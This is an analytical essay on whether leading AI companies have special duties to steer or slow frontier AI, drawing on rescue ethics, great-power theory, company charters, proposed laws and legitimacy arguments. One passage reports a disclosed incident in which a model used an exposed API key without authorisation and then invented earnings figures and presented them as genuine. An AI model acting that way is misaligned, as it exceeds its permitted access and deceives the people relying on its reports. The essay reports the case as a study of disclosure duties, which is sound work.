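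A company that lost first place last week can still steer AI almost as much as before, because most kinds of influence require only being near the front. Miller allows a duty to lapse when a more competent rescuer arrives, but a rival with a better model isn't necessarily better at steering, and it may have got ahead by being reckless. Losing the lead also doesn't repair the effects of years of racing. The company would have a better excuse if it had fallen so far behind that nobody listened to it, though it could still publish what it knew.

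Suppose a third company has never led but copies each of the leader's advances within weeks, and the leader would slow down if this company weren't so close behind. If Armstrong and colleagues' model roughly describes the industry, this company may have contributed as much to the danger as the leader has. It may also be able to help with less sacrifice, by promising to match any slowdown it can verify.

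If the follower refuses to do its share, the leader may wonder whether it has to do that share too. Miller considers five people on a beach who could each save one of five drowning swimmers, but four of them walk away. He thinks the fifth person owes only one rescue as a matter of justice, but has a very strong reason, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, to save the others if the burden isn't excessive. A leader in AI can't always make up for others like this, because its pause soon stops working if the follower keeps developing AI. It can still do more than its share of the work that doesn't depend on the follower, such as safety research that anyone can use.

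Suppose a state could stop every developer. Collins argues in *Distributing States' Duties* that states can bear moral duties because they have their own procedures for making decisions and can carry them out. On the capacity view, this state has a larger duty than any company. It may also have contributed to the race, for example by subsidising data centres or urging its companies to beat a foreign rival.

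Even if steering AI is primarily the job of governments, companies can still have a duty to act when governments don't. Miller imagines a bystander who tells a lifeguard that someone is drowning, and the lifeguard decides to finish his lunch first. The rescue is still the lifeguard's job, and the bystander may use reasonable force to make him do it. But if he won't act in time, she has a humanitarian duty to attempt the rescue herself. Companies that have asked for legislation and been refused are in a similar position, although few people would accept their using force against a government. The cases also differ because a company that steers AI may limit what other people can do, while a bystander who rescues a swimmer exercises no power over the other bathers.

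The last company believes that it could steer well, but only from first place. Its capacity therefore seems to give it a duty to stay ahead, which would also serve its own interests. Suppose that its influence as leader would cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, but the extra competition needed to keep its lead would add three. By its own standard, it should give up the lead. If the numbers were reversed, it would have a good reason to stay in front, but it would be making that judgement with an interest in the answer. Its closest rival could reason the same way, and if both acted on that reasoning, both would speed up in an attempt to make the race safer.

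The capacity to help also seems unlikely to create a duty to acquire more of it. Miller thinks people have no general duty to put themselves where they are likely to have to rescue someone, though he allows that they may have to learn basic skills such as first aid. The leading organisation should use the influence it has, but that duty doesn't justify doing harm to keep its influence.

### Great powers

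Diplomats have argued for two centuries about whether powerful states have special responsibilities. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull described great powers as states that regard themselves, and are recognised by others, as having special rights and duties. On this account, a state with a strong military is a great power only if other states accept it in that role.

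The same idea is central to *Special Responsibilities* (2012), a study of American power by Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues. In a review of the book, Stephen Walt (2013) explains that they would assign special responsibilities to the states and other actors that can do most for the people most vulnerable to a global risk. Those actors could include companies. For climate change, they also consider that the United States helped to cause the problem, as well as having the means to act without impoverishing its people.

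Their case studies also show how these responsibilities can become formal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament. In return for that and other commitments, the other signatories agree not to acquire the weapons, and they can complain when a nuclear power doesn't meet its obligations. No comparable agreement gives an AI company a special role. European competition law does place a special responsibility on dominant firms, but it concerns how they behave in the market and doesn't require them to manage it.

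Critics say powerful states use the language of special responsibility to excuse themselves. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, called her country the "indispensable nation" and said it "sees further than others do". Walt notes that governments sometimes make such claims to win support at home for costly action abroad, or to escape rules that bind weaker states. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons while they work on giving them up.

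Not all talk of special responsibility is insincere. Such claims should be judged by whether they leave the claimant with more obligations or more freedom. An AI company that says its lead obliges it to admit inspectors is accepting an obligation, and outsiders can check whether it complies. They should be more suspicious of a company that says its lead obliges it to build faster, or entitles it to an exemption from a law that binds its competitors.

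In global finance, American dominance has declined, and private firms and informal networks have become more important. In Walt's summary, it is no longer clear whether any single actor is responsible for managing the system. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues more broadly that the tasks people associate with one dominant power have in practice spread among several. Frontier AI looks more like this than like a world with one superpower. Unless the leading developers agree on who does what, each can accept that somebody has a special responsibility but wait for another to act.

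Walt himself objects that great powers rarely behave as the book says they should. The United States and Russia may have cut their nuclear arsenals to save money and stabilise their relations, and both have continued to modernise the weapons they kept. They may still have had a duty to disarm, but their behaviour is a reason not to rely on such duties. Walt thinks cooperation is most likely when the strongest actors see that it serves their own interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race, the leader likewise pauses for selfish reasons once the danger is great enough. Convincing the companies that they are in danger themselves may therefore do more to slow them down than convincing them that they have a duty to everyone else.

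## What the leader would owe: promises and laws

A company with no duty to stay in the lead may still have substantial duties while it leads. A duty to "steer responsibly" is too vague for a board to follow or for anyone else to check. The companies' own promises and several laws are more specific, although very little in them applies only to the leader.

### Six kinds of duty

A duty of care covers a company's own systems. For example, The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that something is safe enough, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. A developer in fifth place with a similar model should do the same.

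The duty to disclose depends more on being in the lead, because the company that reaches a new capability first often meets its dangers first. In September 2026 OpenAI described six cases from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. One model was looking up earnings figures for a Californian county when it found an exposed API key, a kind of password for online services, and used it without authorisation. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as genuine. OpenAI said such examples could help other developers as their systems reached similar capabilities, and it decided to publish reports even before it had fully fixed the behaviour. Disclosure has limits, because details of a security flaw can help attackers and details of a training method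 can speed up rivals, but a description of what went wrong usually reveals much less.

Restraint means delaying training or withholding a model. Assistance means giving others safety techniques, access or staff. A company can also share its gains with people who bear the risks of AI without choosing them, and it can support rules that bind both it and its rivals. Assistance and support for rules are forms of steering. Disclosure and restraint count as steering when a company uses them to change what others do. Sharing gains mostly affects who benefits.

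That same month, Altman complained about companies that promise to slow down, or to be responsible, only if others do. He is right about care and disclosure, since a warning is worth giving whatever a rival does. But restraint may achieve little if the rival carries on, so a company can reasonably attach conditions to a promise of restraint. Other people then need to know what the conditions are, who judges whether they have been met, and what happens if the company breaks its word.

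### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 to explain how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In its Charter, OpenAI states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promises that if a rival that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" is about to reach AGI ahead of it, OpenAI will give up the race and help that rival instead.

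The claim about the cutting edge is weaker than it sounds, because a company can be at the cutting edge in second or third place, and that is enough for most kinds of influence over the field.

The promise to stop and assist is much more demanding, and it takes effect when OpenAI is losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a follower that meant to help the leader finish safely would have an enmity of zero, and the leader could take every precaution and still win. If every company made and kept this promise, they would have far less reason to hurry near the end.

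OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if capabilities kept growing with computing power for only another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On that forecast, Anthropic could soon come close to meeting the trigger. But OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was likely to succeed first and that it was value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI judges each of these points itself and has a commercial reason to reject them all. When the two companies were level in June 2026, it could honestly have denied that Anthropic was ahead.

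The Charter, which remained on OpenAI's website in June 2026, still has some formal force. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring of its for-profit business on condition that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records a parallel agreement with OpenAI.

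OpenAI's newer statements leave out the promise. In April 2026 OpenAI published five principles, in which it expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" but does not promise to stop competing with any of them. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named these principles as its guide. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, was still asking in September whether OpenAI remained committed to stopping and assisting, and what it had done to prepare.

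Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general of both states that they could make OpenAI follow its Charter. Even if they still can, it is hard to imagine a judge ruling that Anthropic is value-aligned and ordering OpenAI to help it.

### Sharing extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, sets out the idea behind Bova and colleagues' example. A company would promise to give away part of any extreme profits and, as with income tax, the rate would rise as those profits made up a larger share of the world's economic output.

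Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company has promised to pay nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of profit above that. If it earned $80 billion, it would owe nothing. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $9 billion on the middle band and $200 billion on the top one, about a tenth of its profit.

A company gives up much less by signing now, when it thinks it has only a small chance of earning trillions, than it would after it had the money. Signing early also creates a binding contract, so later executives and shareholders can't simply change their minds.

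Profit triggers the clause, though, and the most capable developer may not be the most profitable. A leader that kept its best model for internal research might owe nothing for years. The clause also affects safety only indirectly, by making the race less intense, as Bova and colleagues describe.

OpenAI used to have something similar, a cap on its investors' returns, which would have mattered most if the company had become extraordinarily rich. Not For Private Gain points out that the restructuring removed the cap but gave the non-profit shares now worth close to $200 billion. The shares are valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the cap would probably have done more for the public in the extreme case that worried O'Keefe and colleagues.

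### Anthropic's lead condition

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitment to pause with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it commits to pause only if it has a significant lead. Its reasoning is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development.

This is the clearest case of a company tying a duty to being ahead, and how long the duty lasts depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a lead counts as significant if it is longer than two months. A company with a three-month lead could then delay for a month before the condition stopped applying, while one with a six-week lead wouldn't have to delay at all.

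Anthropic judges for itself how far ahead it is. A company wants to look far ahead to attract customers and investors, but it has a reason to call its lead insignificant when a significant one would oblige it to stop. It may also be the only organisation that knows the size of its lead, since its best models may be unreleased.

A lead condition on its own also fails when two companies are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were in mid-2026. It would have required nothing of either, even though their lead over most other developers was large enough to allow a joint delay. A better version would measure the lead of every company willing to pause against the nearest company that was unwilling. The companies would need a way to verify each other's pauses, and perhaps permission from the competition authorities.

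Anthropic therefore probably did more than the condition required when it later delayed its next model, unless its unreleased models were well ahead of everyone else's. OpenAI is badly placed to criticise the condition, because its own framework also makes some safeguards depend on what rivals do.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 would turn several of these duties into law. Mynavi News reports that the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) describes five principles:

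- Developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and they would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
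- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

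His position had toughened since June, when he proposed compulsory tests for models above a computing threshold and a government power to block their deployment. By November he preferred thresholds based on capability to limits on computing power. He also wanted regulators to be able to stop training and internal use, which makes sense if the worst dangers could arise inside a company before it releases anything.

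The effect of the waiting period would depend on which models had to wait. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and the follower finishes an equally capable one in April. With a 90-day wait, the leader can begin using its model for capability research in April. If the follower has to wait as well, it can begin in July, and the leader is still three months ahead. But if the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, the follower can begin in April too, and the leader loses its whole advantage in research.

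Anthropic's 14-day wait has this second form, so it is close to a duty that only a leader can have. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) compares the wait to a control rod that keeps the automation of research from accelerating without human supervision. If this form became law, it would reward companies for finishing second, and a follower could use the leader's wait to catch up. Applying the wait to every developer at each new level would slow the field without changing the ranking, which would benefit whichever company was ahead when the law passed.

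Amodei also wants the law to set only a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on matters like deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety. Keeping liability matters because a developer may know about a danger that the regulator has not imagined.

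Some critics think Amodei has misunderstood what the companies owe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) acknowledges that his plan is more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but reports that AI safety experts expect that it won't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, how long a developer waited between models would matter much less than whether it stopped before building the outlawed AI.

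Amodei rejects a halt partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise applies no matter who is ahead, but it takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders reach a conclusion that would end their business.

### OpenAI's two principles

On the same day, OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first was to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The second was that developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

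OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words, so a model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and published its own models' progress on it, even though that information is competitively sensitive.

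The measure takes little computation and doesn't run out of difficult questions as an exam does. But comparing two companies requires testing their models on the same text, which neither company has used in training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could become more dangerous without crossing the limit. A limit relative to people is even harder to set this way. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next word, so no obvious point on the scale corresponds to human intelligence.

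OpenAI's test for passing the first threshold is more promising. It would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A company could fail that test whether or not it was in the lead.

Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its proposal is therefore the least complete of the five:

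| Promise or proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: stop and assist | A careful rival close to building AGI first | OpenAI | No stated penalty, though state attorneys general might act |
| Windfall Clause | Profits above a set share of world output | Accountants, then courts | A lawsuit over the contract |
| Anthropic's lead condition | Serious danger and a significant lead | Anthropic | Mainly a loss of trust |
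| Amodei's five principles | Training, using or releasing a frontier model | Licensed testers and a government agency | The agency can block the model |
| OpenAI's two principles | Reaching a capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei's proposal has both an outside judge and a way to stop a dangerous model, and a legislature would have to pass it. According to Diario TI, he accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He also describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them easier to try but also to abandon.

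### What Europe asks of dominant firms

European competition law places a special responsibility on dominant firms. This comes from *Michelin v Commission* (1983), in which the European Court of Justice considered discounts that Michelin's Dutch subsidiary offered to tyre dealers. The discounts depended on annual sales targets and made it risky for dealers to buy from anyone else. The Court said in paragraph 57 that a dominant firm, whatever the reasons for its position, has "a special responsibility not to allow its conduct to impair genuine undistorted competition", although being dominant is not itself an offence.

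Under EU competition law, a firm is dominant if it has enough economic power to behave largely independently of its competitors and customers. A dominant firm must avoid some practices that would be lawful for a smaller one, such as loyalty discounts that shut out rivals. The European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abusing its position. This is a precedent for imposing duties on a company because of its position, even if it reached that position by making better products.

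The precedent doesn't extend to steering, since a dominant firm only has to leave room for competition. A technical lead also isn't the same as dominance, because a company could rank first for seven weeks with a modest market share while the company with the second-best model had most of the customers.

A later case comes closer to the problem in AI. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), the nail gun maker Hilti had made it harder for customers to use other companies' nails, and defended itself partly by arguing that those nails were unsafe. The Court of First Instance held that it was not a dominant firm's job to act on its own initiative to get rid of products it considered dangerous. Britain had authorities to enforce its product safety laws, and Hilti could have complained to them.

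A court might give the same answer to a dominant AI company that cut off developers it thought were careless. Anthropic's short-lived practice of secretly giving some AI researchers a weaker model would have been hard to defend on this reasoning if Anthropic had been dominant. But the judges in Hilti could point to a regulator with the power to act. When a leading AI company sees a rival doing something dangerous, there may be no such regulator to call, which is a good reason for it to support laws that create one.

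### Whom the AI laws bind

California's Senate Bill 53 isn't unusual in ignoring who is first. The EU's and New York's laws also define a class of developers, mostly by the computing power used in training or by revenue:

| Law | Computing threshold | Other test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
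| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Amodei lists Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, alongside the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

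The EU's test comes closest to ranking companies because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, but it covers every model that matches them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so unless the developer can show otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

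Computing power is an unreliable guide to who leads. On Epoch AI's speculative estimates, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and training GPT-5 only about 7 × 10^25. GPT-5, which topped Epoch's index in August 2025, may therefore have been below the American threshold while the lower-scoring Grok 4 was well above it. That doesn't exempt OpenAI, because the law covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. But a new company that took the lead with an efficient method might not be covered, and neither would the weather-forecasting company that stumbled on a better way to train.

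These laws mainly require care and disclosure. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. None of the three laws in the table requires a company to slow down because it is ahead, help a careful rival, or campaign for better rules.

California's Senate Bill 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, so a company that promises more risks larger penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the bill and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models used only internally. The new framework lacks that commitment and applies largely to models deployed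 externally. Anthropic had also written a narrower document for the law. Companies that write their own rules and face fines for breaking them have a reason to write easy ones, so a legislature that wants restraint from the leaders will probably have to specify it in the law.

### Whether to spend a lead or keep it

Two of the supposed duties conflict. According to Anthropic's policy, a lead allows a company to slow down, while according to OpenAI's Charter, a company needs to be at the cutting edge to have influence. A leader that accepts both ideas has to decide whether to use up its lead on safety or protect it so that it can go on steering AI.

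Suppose a company is four months ahead and its next model needs three months of safety work. If it does the work, it will still be a month ahead, and its influence over recruits, governments and rivals will hardly change. It will lose some opportunities to decide who gets a new capability first, or to study a danger before anyone else has to deal with it. Those opportunities are valuable, but skipping the safety work to keep them would defeat their purpose.

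The best argument for waiting is that the lead might do more good later, when models are more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. Suppose a month of delay in two years will be worth three times as much as a month today. Waiting makes sense only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of still having the lead then. OpenAI's April 2026 lead over Anthropic in released models disappeared quickly, which suggests that the chance is lower. Trying to keep the lead would also mean racing for two years, which would push everyone else to go faster.

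A company that still wants to save its lead for later could promise in advance to use it to slow down when its models reach a particular level of capability, and let an outsider decide when they have reached it. Without such a promise, the company can keep postponing, because executives who find a reason not to slow down this year will probably find one next year, when the competition may be even closer.

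The decision is harder if the company is only one month ahead and needs three months. Doing all the work would probably put it two months behind a rival that might be less careful. The company could do the most urgent work first, publish what it has learned about the danger and offer to match any delay by the rival that it can verify. Even if it fell two months behind, it would still be close enough to influence the field.

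If the company believes its own model could cause a catastrophe, a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for going ahead. Finishing first would help only if it stopped the rival from building a dangerous model too. No lead in 2026 gave a company that power, so the likelier result would be two dangerous models instead of one.

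## By what right a company steers

When a leading company decides whether to use its lead to work on safety, it also decides how soon other people get the benefits and face the dangers of a better model. Nobody outside the company votes on that, and many of the people affected aren't customers. Critics object that a duty to steer would give unelected executives authority over a matter that belongs to the public. The executives' good intentions don't answer this objection, because it concerns who decides as well as what they decide.

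### Why good aims are not enough

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines having power over someone as being able to significantly affect their interests, options or beliefs when they can't do the same to you. He thinks such power is sometimes acceptable but always needs a justification, because it exposes people to interference and puts them on unequal terms with whoever holds it. If it also shapes the rules they live under, they no longer govern themselves.

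A full justification of power has to cover what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Good aims address only what the power is for. The holder should also treat like cases alike, explain its decisions and let people challenge them. Finally, it needs the right to exercise the power, which Lazar calls authority, and in important matters that right should come from the people subject to the power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of a defendant who might ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, gets to set bail conditions. Joe might set fairer conditions, but without authority he couldn't oblige anyone to follow them.

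Lazar's own example is closer to AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials wanted phone apps to trace the contacts of infected people, but the apps worked properly only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that choice. He sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance.

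*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) argues that competence alone doesn't give anyone a right to exercise power. On this view, an AI company would not gain that right just because its executives understood the technology better than legislators do. Using power wisely may strengthen a claim to authority, but the holder still needs authorisation from the political community. The paper allows that a good enough end can justify unauthorised power, provided that every other way of achieving something comparably valuable would be at least as objectionable. Even then, the people subject to that power have a legitimate complaint. A company that alone knew of an imminent catastrophe could use this exception to justify acting for a few days. It would be much harder to justify managing an industry's pace for years this way, since there would be time to ask a legislature.

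Lazar thinks these demands are strictest when the stakes are high and someone is governing, which means setting and enforcing rules for other people. A company that publishes safety research or argues for a law isn't governing anyone, because its audience can ignore it. Delaying its own model affects customers, but they can usually go to a rival. Deciding who may use a capability that nobody else offers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, is closer to governing. A private agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would be closer still, because customers would have nowhere else to go.

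Secrecy makes a company's steering of AI harder to justify. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. None of them can prove they hold the post, so their orders carry no authority. He concludes that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them have the right to do so and are following the rules. By this standard, Anthropic's hidden downgrade of Fable 5 for AI researchers was worse than an open refusal would have been, even if the purpose was the same.

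### The unilateralist's curse

A company also has a practical reason to distrust its own judgement, however good its motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the step's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic agent acts, so harmful steps happen too often even though nobody is selfish or biased.

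Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step safe and taking it. The chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. For *N* developers that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If one of the five promises never to take the step, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will.

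The mistake can also go the other way. If a step requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic agent decides, and good ideas fail too often. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution in this way. Suppose each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step harmful. The results then depend on the rule for deciding:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a safe step doesn't |
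|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does so well here only because the errors are independent. Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers, run similar tests and profit from the same answers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of error would be 10% under every rule.

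So the result counts against restraint as well as action, but less strongly against restraint in an AI race. At present any developer can go ahead alone, as in the first row. One that holds back by mistake rarely deprives the world of much, because a rival soon takes the same step. But if a leader far ahead of everyone else is mistakenly cautious, the public goes without the benefits of its model for as long as the lead lasts. A company with a longer lead therefore has more reason to consult others before withholding something valuable.

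A joint slowdown needs everyone to take part, so it belongs in the last row. If slowing down would be wise and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses and prevents it. A company that doubts a slowdown most others favour therefore has some reason to join anyway.

Publishing is different because one company can do it alone. In the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive* magazine then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. A leading company with a duty to warn should be wary of deciding alone to publish a dangerous technique.

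Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should require a higher estimated benefit before acting alone. In one of their models, a sole agent should go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of four agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above zero by about the size of a typical error. Agents can also defer to existing laws and institutions, or hold a vote and accept the result even if they still disagree with it.

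They leave open who should vote. If only those able to take a step can vote, the vote excludes people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. In AI, that would exclude researchers who refused to build frontier models because of the danger, along with everyone else the models affect. A vote among five companies would reduce random mistakes, but it would not correct for their shared interest in going ahead, and it would still fail Lazar's test of who decides.

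A well-known example of why deferring to a group can be wrong is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, although the wider public might not have. His case gives an AI company good reason to pay more attention to public institutions than to the consensus of its industry.

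### The charge of self-interest

Many critics doubt that the companies' motives are good. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

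Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes a similar case about cost and calls coordinated pacing "a cartel with a chaplain". A company needs lawyers and government contacts to deal with audits, deadlines for reporting incidents and approval before release. He says a $100 million training run is a trivial expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

The timing adds to the suspicion, because warnings about the power of Anthropic's models could also have helped to sell its shares. The shares began trading on 19 November, after Amodei's first pacing essay and 11 days before the second. The Business Times describes the listing as the biggest in history. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the second essay.

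Alberto replies that Amodei was calling for regulation long before he had the power to influence it, and that a chief executive who has to satisfy investors can still care about other things. Anthropic also warned investors repeatedly before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site. Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so they are only weak evidence of sincerity. The essay's timing is also only weak evidence that Amodei was insincere, since he would probably have written much the same essay in a year with no listing.

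The heavier duties in California and New York depend on high revenue, so a start-up paying for a single $100 million training run would probably escape them. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Such limits protect small companies while they are behind, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the incumbents. A legislature could reduce this problem by charging the largest developers for everyone's safety tests.

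OpenAI faces a different accusation. In April it published a 13-page paper that asked people to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the working day, and critics called its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*). The companies' leaders are suspicious of each other too. SiliconANGLE reports that on a podcast in August, Altman worried about people who "feel a need to protect the world" and would give up a lot of liberty for safety. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* also interprets this as a reference to Amodei. By the end of November, Altman was calling for limits on superintelligence himself.

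His company, OpenAI, replies more generally that power over AI should be spread widely. It says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI also argues, in *Introducing AI Futures*, that the balance of power is wrong if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. This is a fair point against a company that restricts a model for everyone's good. But OpenAI sells access, so the argument also suits its business and needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

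### The demand for a ban

Other critics say the companies are asking for too little. Casar and Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In his view, a company's good intentions hardly matter, because Congress should set the limits.

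Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think scientists and regulators can't reliably predict what a model might do. They worry that approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Like Le Pogam, they call this regulatory capture, but he fears rules strong enough to keep new companies out, while they fear rules too weak to stop the existing ones. Both problems could occur at once if the rules demanded a lot of expensive paperwork but rarely blocked a model.

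Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI makes the most useful criticism, because Anthropic could prove him wrong. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.

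Anthropic's record is somewhat better in the states, where it has supported several transparency laws. In his November essay, Amodei also backed three federal bills tightening export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times. But those bills would mostly restrict chipmakers and foreign buyers, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting them. He has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. The best evidence that he means it would be sustained lobbying for a federal law that could stop one of Anthropic's own models.

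### When governments overrule companies

Governments have already shown that they can refuse to be steered. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The same month, Axios reported that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

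The Trump administration would not make anyone slow down, but it was willing to encourage outside checks. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

In June the government had gone much further, with the order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, including Claude Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic needed a licence to offer the models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. It had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost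 access, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

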